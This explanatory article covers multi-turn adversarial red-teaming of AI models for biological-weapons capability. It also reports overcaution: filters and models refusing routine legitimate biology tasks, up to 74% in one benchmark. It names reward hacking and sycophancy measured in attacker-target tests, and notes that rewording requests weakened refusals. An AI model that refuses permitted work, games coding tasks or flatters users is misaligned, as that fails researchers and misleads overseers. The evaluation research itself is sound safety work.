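# Multi-turn adversarial testing of AI models for dangerous biological capabilities

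## What these tests are and where they came from

Multi-turn adversarial testing measures how much dangerous help an AI model will give over a conversation. In its automated form, one language model, the attacker, plays a person seeking something harmful, and the model being tested, the target, answers. A judge, which may be a third model or a human expert, scores the answers against a written rubric. A turn is one message to the target and the target's reply. Evaluators run these tests on many subjects, including surveillance and influence operations. In biology, they test whether the model could help someone make or use a biological weapon.

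### Why biology

Large language models learn biology, among many other subjects, from the scientific papers and online discussions in their training data. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives one developer's reasons for worrying about biology in particular. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike attacks with weapons that have more local effects. Materials and standard laboratory equipment have also become cheaper and easier to get, which has weakened an unplanned safeguard for the public. Anthropic considers the risk improbable but with very large potential consequences, and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about how large the risk is. By July 2025, every leading AI company that had published a safety framework had included biological risk in it.

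The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of questions about troubleshooting in the laboratory. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on it to scoring comfortably above them, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities.

This is hard to manage because medical knowledge and dangerous knowledge overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A vaccine researcher and someone who means harm may therefore ask a model nearly the same question, and the model has only the text of the conversation to tell them apart.

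### Refusals and filters

Developers try to stop models from giving harmful help at two levels. The first is the model itself, which they train to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described the usual methods in its July 2025 *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Both methods shape how the model responds to requests. The Forum lists removing knowledge from the model under a separate heading.

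Developers add filters outside the model, usually smaller AI systems called classifiers that read what the user sends and what the model writes, and step in when they detect forbidden material. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead. Classifiers sometimes block harmless questions (false positives) or miss harmful ones (false negatives). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would annoy legitimate users. In August 2026 it loosened the classifier, which reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. The classifier still blocks requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, where beneficial and harmful uses are hard to tell apart.

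Because the filters are separate, a company can sell one model under two sets of rules. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Test results can depend heavily on which layer of a model's safeguards is tested. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, several versions of one model: some with all the safeguards of the finished product, one with the biological filters switched off, and one with neither filters nor refusals for biology. On one set of harmful requests, an early version without filters rarely refused, while the versions with full safeguards refused every time. Testing only the finished product would therefore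 have missed the weakness. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all the requests even without the filters.

### Benchmarks, red teams and controlled studies

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts existing work into three main methods.

Benchmark evaluations are sets of questions or tasks that an evaluator can give to any model and usually score by machine. One example, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions, many with original photographs and micrographs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* (2025). Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and their results are easy to compare, which probably explains their popularity. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up around 40% of the biological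 evaluations in Anthropic's published model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

Red-team exercises take their name from cybersecurity, where a "red team" imitates an attacker to find weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as dynamic, adversarial and interactive: the tester simulates deliberate misuse, sees how the model responds and continues from there. The Forum's *What is red teaming?* (2023) gives two early examples. OpenAI recruited 41 outside specialists, some of them in biological risk, to probe GPT-4 before its release. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months of 2023 with biosecurity experts who tested how far its model could help a bad actor.

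Controlled studies measure how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. One group uses the model, another uses other resources such as internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Such a study comes closer to measuring how much a model could help someone cause biological harm, but a well-powered one costs millions of dollars.

The Forum's appendix, which is not meant to be exhaustive, lists 18 public documents on biological evaluations from 2023 and 2024. Twelve involve benchmarks, six red-teaming and six controlled studies, with some documents using two methods. An automated adversarial conversation does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. It is interactive and hostile like a red-team exercise, but a machine can run it hundreds of times and score the results as a percentage, like a benchmark.

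A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, the same for every model and unaffected by its answers. In an adaptive test, each message depends on what the model being tested has said so far. Job interviews are similar: if an applicant mentions having managed a warehouse, a good interviewer drops the planned question and asks about the warehouse. But because no two applicants get quite the same interview, a dispute about which of them did better is harder to settle.

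### Why evaluators wanted automation

Skilled human red-teamers can follow up a surprising answer, check a technical claim and notice when a fluent reply is wrong, but they are few and their time is limited. Clarke (2026) writes in *Beyond manual red teaming* that experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to explore a whole field of misuse. When seven specialists from SecureBio worked through an ordinary chat window, the median session produced five conversations, though some conversations ran to 50 messages. Coverage is also uneven. Two experts who start with the same question soon diverge as they follow the model's answers or their own instincts, and they may examine one area closely and miss another entirely. Manual sessions are also hard to repeat on another model, or on a later version of the same one, because nobody can hold the same conversation twice. Clarke's company, Faculty,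 has an interest in stressing these limits because it built an automated tool, ARES, to ease them. But Anthropic raised the problem in 2023, before ARES existed. In its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, it called red-teaming "more art than science" and argued that nobody could compare models meaningfully without a repeatable process.

Researchers had already used one model to test another. The same brief describes a Google DeepMind experiment on a conversational version of its language model Gopher. An attacker model wrote opening questions, Gopher answered them as the target, and an automatic judge picked out the harmful replies. Together, the versions of this method produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive responses. But the experiment looked for harms such as offensive language and leaked personal data, which a judge can recognise without expertise in virology.

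In comments to the US standards agency NIST, SecureBio asked for structured, scalable biological red-teaming alongside static benchmarks. But in a December 2024 brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that automated red-teaming was still "under development" and that people generally did the work. In a companion brief published the same day, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Forum wrote that some companies already used automated red-teaming, though human experts often carried out the exercises. The briefs may differ simply because the companion covered every kind of risk, not only biology.

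In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed a grant to Faculty for automated red-teaming of biosecurity risks, which funded ARES. Developers now also regularly include multi-turn tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate headings for static and multi-turn tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, and another for mental health benchmarks in which simulated users behave adversarially.

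Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, but it improved in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons. This is weak evidence about the effect of the format, because the decline came mainly from requests about illegal drugs. It does show that a developer cannot infer one result from the other.

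Either a person or a program can run a multi-turn test, and an automated test can consist of a single question. Human experts still test models by hand. Clarke calls this manual red-teaming indispensable, and in Faculty's own trial it remained better than automated testing for creative and nuanced exploration.

### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Failing a rule-out test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, while passing a rule-in test is good evidence that it is. Suppose an employer needs a fluent speaker of Portuguese. Ordering a coffee in Portuguese is a rule-out test. An applicant who cannot do it is not fluent, but passing proves very little, since a tourist with a phrasebook could do the same. Interpreting at a live court hearing is a rule-in test. Anyone who can do it is fluent, but many fluent speakers would struggle, so failing does not show that an applicant lacks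 fluency.

A good rule-out test has a low P(fail | dangerous), the chance that a dangerous model fails the test, and a good rule-in test has a low P(pass | not dangerous), the chance that a model that isn't dangerous passes it. A test can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, asks developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In its hypothetical example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Picking the right option is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or above is only minor evidence that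 the model has that skill, and calls for further testing. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their requirements to apply to red-teaming, but do not present the standard as sufficient for it. An evaluator who wants such thresholds for an adversarial conversation has to justify them separately.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that better scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out the possibility that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It switched on stronger protections as a precaution. This was a much weaker claim than saying the model would provide such help. By August 2026, the company was writing more firmly that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

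Ruling out a dangerous capability also depends on how hard the tester tried. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes test scores as typically lower bounds on what a model can do, because a determined user with more time and better tools may get more out of it. Wrongly ruling out a capability could end in catastrophe, which is much worse than a false alarm that wastes effort and keeps useful help from researchers.

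All this was developed mainly for tests of a model's knowledge, and it is harder to apply to an adversarial conversation. The test "succeeds" when the judge decides that the attacker model has obtained harmful output, and "fails" otherwise. A failure can have several causes. The target may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had the knowledge and refused to share it. A filter may have blocked the answer. The attacker model may have prompted the target poorly, or the judge may have mistaken a harmful reply for a harmless one.

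It is unclear what an evaluator can conclude when one of these tests elicits a harmful answer, or when it fails to. Yet safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a system is safe, often assume that if a model does not show a capability under testing, it probably cannot do harm with it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) spells out this premise. When a test does elicit an answer that a judge marks as harmful, that answer may be wrong, freely available, or useless to anyone without a laboratory. There is not even a settled way to tell whether biological safeguards work, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

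## Capability, willingness and the strength of safeguards

To work out why an adversarial conversation produced nothing harmful, evaluators need to measure three quantities separately.

Capability is what a model can do without refusal training or filters. On a set of test questions, it is the share the model would get right if it tried every one. Willingness is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that the model tries to answer, regardless of how good the answers are. The strength of the safeguards is how hard a determined person has to work to get harmful help from the whole system, including both refusal training and separate filters.

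A locksmith may be able to open a safe but unwilling to open it for a stranger. The locksmith's firm may also check who owns a safe before sending anyone out. A stranger who fails to get the safe opened has learned almost nothing about the locksmith's skill.

Willingness and safeguards overlap, because refusal training is a safeguard that makes a model less willing to answer. But a filter can block an answer the model was about to give, and a model that refuses a plain request may answer a persistent user.

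A single transcript can reflect a model's capability, its willingness and the strength of its safeguards. In a hypothetical four-turn conversation, the target declines the first request and answers the second correctly, with material from an undergraduate textbook. A filter cuts off the third reply after one sentence. The fourth reply is long, confident and wrong in a way that only a virologist would notice. A judge that gives the whole conversation one score might call it harmful because of the fourth reply, even though that reply would not help an attacker. The score would also not show what the target knew about the first request, or what it would have written in the third turn without the filter.

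### How to score a refusal

The same problem affects ordinary tests of knowledge, where it is easier to see. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers only 10 and gets 8 right, while Model B answers all 100 and gets 65 right.

| How the evaluator treats refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 8% | 65% |
| Leave them out | 80% | 65% |
| Count them as right | 98% | 65% |

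Model A looks either very poor or excellent depending on whether evaluators score its refusals as zero or leave them out, a choice unrelated to its knowledge of biology. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which covers tests of how persuasive models are, explains what each option measures. Scoring every refusal as zero shows what users of the released model would get, and leaving refusals out shows how well the model does when it cooperates.

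Neither score is the model's capability, which has two parts:

capability = P(answers) × P(right | answers) + P(refuses) × P(would have been right | refuses)

Counting refusals as wrong gives only the first part, which for Model A is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Leaving them out gives P(right | answers), or 0.8. We can't tell from the refusals how often the model would have been right on those questions, so Model A's capability could be anywhere from 8%, if it would have got all 90 wrong, to 98%, if it would have got them all right.

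Leaving out refusals can distort a comparison because models refuse questions that look dangerous rather than random ones, and in biology those may well be more specialised and harder than the rest. Suppose that half of the 100 questions are easy and half are hard, and that Model B gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. If the 10 questions Model A answered were all easy, its 80% would look better than Model B's 65%, even though Model B does better on easy questions. Comparing the two models on only the questions that both answered would be fairer, but it would leave out the hard questions, which probably matter most for biological risk.

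For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports both a raw score and an adjusted score that counts refusals as successes, which it treats as a conservative upper bound. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% raw and 90.00% adjusted. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether Astra outperformed the experts depends on how refusals are counted. On a test of repairing published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36% raw and 45.37% adjusted, both below the 54% threshold, so the treatment of refusals doesn't change the conclusion.

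An upper bound is a sensible choice for ruling out danger because it cannot understate what the model knows about the test questions. But it rises as a model becomes more cautious, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than new capability. Raw scores, by contrast, can understate what a model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the older GPT-5.4 looks weak on its chart for the same 60-question test because the chart ignores refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 65% raw and 83.8% after adjusting for refusals.

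### GPT-5.5 with its filters off

In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off the biological filters but left the models' refusal training in place. The results therefore fall between the model's full capability and what the finished product would provide.

Refusals had little effect on the model's scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets. The newer version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 56.2% on a test of molecular biology methods and 64.7% on a test about human pathogens. On World-Class Bio, 96 open questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 53.2%. These scores beat those of every human expert who took the tests, except one who had answered only two of the World-Class Bio questions. The model refused nothing on the first two tests, 0.1% of attempts on the third and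 4.9% on World-Class Bio. The low refusal rates may be partly due to SecureBio's choice of questions, since the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

Refusals made comparisons with other models harder. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign on its charts. On World-Class Bio, OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of attempts and scored 63.2% on the rest, about ten points above GPT-5.5. Counting its refusals as wrong would lower its score to about 53% and erase that lead.

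SecureBio also set longer tasks in which the model could run code and search the web. The model refused many of these, but its refusals often withheld only part of the answer. On one task it refused wholly or partly in 23% of attempts, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On several protein-design tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts in which it did not refuse. This would be impossible if refusals always withheld the answer, because a model that gave no answer in 70% of attempts could score at most 30%. On one of these tasks, every attempt contained a refusal, but the model still earned marks. It suggested a safer alternative, and its work on that alternative also met many of the original task's criteria.

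SecureBio excluded every attempt that contained a refusal from its corrected scores on the protein-design tasks, even if the rest of the reply earned marks. This rule is consistent, but it discards some direct evidence of capability. Counting every reply that contains a refusal as safe would also be a mistake.

Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, then spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions to test the models' knowledge and their willingness to answer high-risk questions. The models tended to discuss dangerous subjects in general terms but withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit the help a novice could get, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from high-level research direction.

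Two of the three scientists could not establish the full extent of the models' knowledge in their own areas of virology because the models refused so often. On subjects that prompted fewer refusals, the newer version gave consistently strong and accurate answers, but it sometimes misread published papers. On at least one occasion, it kept defending a false conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error. A judge without the scientist's knowledge could easily have scored that answer as good.

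SecureBio did not systematically test the safeguards against determined attempts to bypass them, although its scientists noticed that rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal. SecureBio said it was uncertain how well the safeguards would hold up against a highly motivated user. The assessment is therefore good evidence of GPT-5.5's knowledge, weaker evidence of its willingness, and very little evidence of how strong its safeguards were.

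### BioTIER: refusing the right questions

Other tests measure willingness directly. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a set of 542 prompts that 15 experts with doctorates wrote by hand and reviewed in three rounds. They sorted the prompts by who should get an answer:

- 249 prompts concern the narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for general users, and the team recommends removing the material from training data too.
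- 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse these for the public but could answer them for vetted scientists.
- 144 concern harmless biology, including harmless questions on risky-sounding subjects. Models should always answer these.

The first two groups form the "refuse" set, and the harmless prompts form the "permit" set. The two scores need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the refuse set and zero on the permit set.

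Marshall and colleagues gave each model each prompt ten times, with no follow-up questions. If a filter blocked the reply, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information the prompt asked for. A reply that did counted as an answer even if it was incomplete or included warnings, and one with only generic information counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed about 96% of the time, though they could have agreed on a wrong classification.

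This rule differs from the one SecureBio used for GPT-5.5's protein-design tasks, even though the BioTIER team also works at SecureBio. A reply that declines and then supplies much of the answer would count as a refusal in the protein-design tasks but as an answer in BioTIER. BioTIER's rule seems better for measuring safeguards, because an attacker would care about the content of a reply, not whether it opened with a refusal. Because the rules differ, readers cannot compare refusal rates from the two tests without checking what each one counted.

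Refusal rates on the refuse set varied widely across the 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, though some models' rates changed by more than ten percentage points within weeks. Only 10 of the 398 prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Even the four strictest models shared a weakness on one theme, which accounted for over 40% of the prompts they wrongly answered. Marshall and colleagues withhold the theme for safety reasons.

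Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts in the permit set. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on the refuse set, answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The harmless questions they refused were mostly about risky subjects rather than biology in general. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these mistakes as errors of judgement on borderline questions, not blanket refusals. Stricter safeguards don't always make models refuse so many harmless prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% after Google changed its safeguards, with almost no effect on the harmless prompts.

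Among the open-weight models tested, meaning those that anyone can download, the best refused 47.1% of BioTIER's refuse set. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model, Beam, refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are averages over several categories of harm and over the turns of a conversation, so they cannot be compared with BioTIER's results.

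Refusal rate alone can also be a poor way to rank models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, written in groups of three that set the same kind of task for proteins of differing risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The study measured how well models distinguished risky proteins from harmless ones using Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refused 95% of both would score zero. Grok 4.20 ranked first on this measure but seventh on overall refusals. Half of the 18 frontier models also hedged on the riskiest prompts while still giving some help, which a simple count of refusals and answers misses. The prompts were research tasks, however, so it is debatable whether a model should have refused even the riskiest ones.

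BioTIER does not check whether an answer was accurate or useful. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on the information a user could get, not a measure of uplift. They also did not test multi-turn conversations or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 96.4% shows only how the model handles a plain first request.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: blocking ordinary work

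In BioTIER, the danger is in the wording of the prompt. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are models that can open files and use software tools, could find a danger that was not visible in the prompt. It includes 46 fictional tasks that resemble ordinary research but conceal a biosecurity hazard in the attached data. It also includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. Many of these tasks contain alarming words for legitimate reasons. Developing an antivenom, for instance, involves working with a toxin.

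They tested 16 configurations, each pairing one model with one program for running it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine, legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

Most of these refusals came from filters rather than from the models. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model. The model refused another 4% of all the tasks, which was about 7% of those that reached it. Reporting only the total of 44% would make the model look far less willing to help with ordinary biology than it was.

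Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to surface wording. Configurations that refused more of the harmless, routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. This is not conclusive, since a developer that was stricter about everything would produce the same pattern. But strictness alone would not explain why the routine tasks, which contained more alarming words, were refused more often than the hazardous ones.

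The team also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. In one configuration, GPT-5.5's filter again blocked 40% of the routine tasks, but the model now rejected a third of those that reached it, up from about 7%. It also caught slightly more of the concealed hazards, though Wintermute and colleagues call this improvement preliminary because so few tasks got past the filters. The higher rejection rate for routine tasks suggests that a model's apparent caution depends heavily on what the evaluator asks it to do.

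A model with a low refusal rate on the hazardous tasks may have failed to notice the hazard rather than been willing to cause harm. It had to inspect the data and work out what was there before it could refuse for the right reason, so refusing correctly in this test is partly a matter of capability. A high refusal rate on the routine tasks isn't always a mistake, because Wintermute and colleagues deliberately chose work with some potential for misuse and leave developers to decide how strict to be.

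Strict safeguards hinder researchers. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the benchmark's creators, who said in May 2026 of using the leading models for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration". LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, helped to build the benchmark.

A newer model, Grok 4.6, did better on both halves of the test. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) gives LatchBio's results, in which Grok refused 59.2% of the tasks with a concealed hazard, missing about four in ten, and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model LatchBio had tested scored above 50% on both. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself rather than from filters, which suggests that a model that can examine the data can sometimes judge a task better than a filter that reacts to the task's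 wording.

### Which version to test

To measure capability, an evaluator should test a version of the model without refusal training or filters, which developers call "helpful-only" or "railfree". Removing only the filters can leave refusals that interfere with the test, as happened with GPT-5.5 after OpenAI disabled its filters. To measure the strength of the safeguards, the evaluator should test the system that users will get.

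SecureBio's published principles commit it to testing model versions as close as possible to the finished product, to also asking developers for versions without filters or safety training, and to disclosing which version it used for each result.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task about the screening of DNA orders on which the railfree version of the model got the highest score SecureBio had ever recorded. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused the task. Someone who saw only the refusal might have concluded that the model could not do it.

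A helpful-only version can be an imperfect guide to the released model's capability. On one protein-prediction task, OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. On another prediction task, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.42. Differences this small may be noise, or the extra training may have changed more than the refusals. OpenAI handled the discrepancy on the protein task by reporting the higher score.

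| Version of the system | What a test of it can measure | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training, no filters | Capability | It says nothing about what an ordinary user could get |
| Refusal training only | How well the model refuses by itself | It can understate the protection in the finished product |
| Finished product, plain requests | Default refusals, including refusals of harmless work | Plain requests put little pressure on the safeguards |
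| Finished product, persistent adversary | Strength of the safeguards | A weak adversary or an ignorant model makes them look strong |

Evaluators can easily compare results from different rows by mistake. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested refused fewer dangerous BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.4 did, but only the GPT-5.4 result included filters. SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion about how the two would compare in use. When it ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release, with the safeguards in place, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. This was a fairer test of the product, although it still used single, plain requests. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra apply adversarial pressure, but to the model without its production filters, so they measure only one layer of its protection.

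The reasoning settings used in testing also matter. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at maximum effort. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave open how the model would respond to a harmful request at maximum effort.

It is most informative to run the same adversarial conversations against both the railfree version and the finished product. Suppose the finished product gives harmful answers in 5% of conversations. If the railfree version gives them in 70%, the safeguards are preventing most of the harmful answers the attacker would otherwise get. If the railfree version gives them in only 6%, the safeguards are making little difference, because the model rarely gives this attacker harmful answers even without them.

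## The attacker, the target and the judge

An evaluator cannot hold exactly the same adversarial conversation with two versions of a model. If the version without guardrails answers the first message and the finished product declines it, the attacker model will write a different second message to each. The evaluator can only keep the procedure the same: the goal, the attacker model and its instructions, the turn limit, and the judge with its rubric. Changing any of these can change the score even when the target stays the same.

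### How a test runs

Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations. It looks for behaviour such as deception and flattery, not biological risk, but biological tests such as ARES and the small prototype *Biorisk-gym* use the same three roles. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* sets out the steps:

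1. The evaluator writes a goal, which is a short description of the situation to test.
2. The attacker model plans a scenario and sends the first message.
3. The target replies. It receives the conversation and whatever background the attacker has supplied, but not the goal or the attacker's plan.
4. The attacker model reads the reply and writes the next message. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the attacker ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit.
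5. The judge reads the whole transcript and gives a score from 1 to 10 on each part of the rubric, with written reasons that point to particular messages.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* gives a default limit of 30 turns. The attacker can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently, unless the evaluator turns this option off. Only the attacker keeps a record of the abandoned branch. Backtracking affects how to count results, because a conversation with three abandoned branches gives the target four chances to produce something harmful.

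### What makes a test adaptive

In an adaptive test, the next message is a function of the conversation so far. If g is the goal, m₁ to mₜ are the attacker's messages and r₁ to rₜ are the target's replies, then

next message = f(g, m₁, r₁, …, mₜ, rₜ)

where f is the attacker model with its instructions. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same history can still lead to different next messages.

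A scripted conversation also has several turns, but the evaluator writes all the messages beforehand and sends them regardless of how the target replies. Asking a single question many times, as BioTIER does, is different because each attempt starts with no history.

*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to a user's state, gives every model the same scripted user messages in six three-turn scenarios. In six others, a simulated user writes each message in response to the model. The study treats several outcomes of these simulated conversations, such as how many turns a problem took to resolve, as diagnostic only and leaves them out of its benchmark results. By contrast, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) bases its published scores on 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten models.

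Scripted and adaptive attackers are both defensible choices. If two targets receive the same scripted messages, any difference between their results comes from the targets, apart from chance and scoring errors. But a script can stop making sense, for example if the target asks a question in its first reply and the second message ignores it. An adaptive attacker can answer the question, but then the two targets have faced different tests. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by analysing each pairing of attacker and target separately, since both models produce the conversation.

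### How a weak attacker makes a target look safe

Suppose a target would give harmful help in 40 of 100 competently conducted conversations. The attacker model refuses in 25 of the 100, which leaves 75 real tests, and the target gives harmful help in 30 of those. The judge misses three of the 30. The evaluator reports an attack success rate of 27% instead of 40%, entirely because of the attacker and the judge. Leaving out the 25 failed tests would raise the figure to 27 out of 75, or 36%.

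Attacker models can refuse to take part because developers train them, like the targets, to turn down harmful requests. Slater and colleagues used Petri to test three kinds of bad behaviour in coding tasks, including following harmful instructions. In two of their three set-ups for harmful instructions, safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of their two attacker models, over possible cybersecurity risk, so they had to drop it from their analysis of that behaviour. Their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, refused so often that they replaced it with a panel of three open-weight models. They expect attacker refusals to be a growing problem for independent researchers. The problem is probably at least as bad in biology, where developers apply some of their strictest filters.

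Testing software can hide these gaps. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that many tools record any attempt they cannot score as a failed attack, including attempts that ended in an error or that a provider blocked. Suppose a judge flags 90% of genuine successes and 10% of genuine failures. A flag is then nine times as likely after a success as after a failure. If 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures cannot be scored, and the software records them all as failures, the judge flags only 63% of successes and 9% of failures:

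(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.63 / 0.09 = 7

Each flag is now weaker evidence, and the test misses 37% of the successes instead of 10%. This kind of loss seems likely in biology, because a cautious judge is most likely to refuse to grade the transcripts with the most dangerous content.

If a filter blocks the target's reply in a test of the finished product, the block is a real result and belongs in the score. Petri's judge also rates the quality of the test itself, including whether the attacker ran a valid scenario and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises users to check these ratings before trusting the target's scores.

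An attacker model may also accept its role but lack the necessary knowledge of biology. When GPT-5.5 defended a false conclusion, SecureBio's scientist recognised the error and pointed it out. An attacker model without that knowledge might accept a vague or mistaken answer and move on, and the transcript would then show less than the target could provide. When Anthropic released Petri, it acknowledged that using current AI systems as attackers fundamentally limits the tests.

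*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 600 attacker-target pairings and found that attack success drops sharply once the target's general ability exceeds the attacker's. An evaluator who used the same attacker model for years might therefore see success rates fall as targets became more capable, even if safeguards had not improved.

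Slater and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attacker can matter. The table gives the average score over 20 conversations for each pairing, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse. "Reward hacking" here means cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution, and "sycophancy" means supporting a bad change to the code because the user insists on it.

| Behaviour | Target | Score with GPT-5.6 Sol as attacker | Score with Grok 4.5 as attacker |
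|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Both targets look almost free of reward hacking when GPT-5.6 Sol is the attacker, but not when Grok 4.5 is. Grok 4.5 isn't simply the stronger attacker, because when it was also the target, it drew out a lower sycophancy score than GPT-5.6 Sol did. With so few conversations, the sycophancy differences could be partly due to chance, but the reward-hacking differences are probably too large for that.

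The attacker's instructions and background material also affect the results. When Grok 4.5 tested itself for reward hacking, Slater and colleagues raised the average score from 1.32 to 9.07 by changing only the background material they gave the attacker. Part of this effect disappeared when they described the same behaviour in different terms. They recommend trying several attacker models before settling on one. None of these tests involved biology, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but an evaluator would need a good reason to assume it is small.

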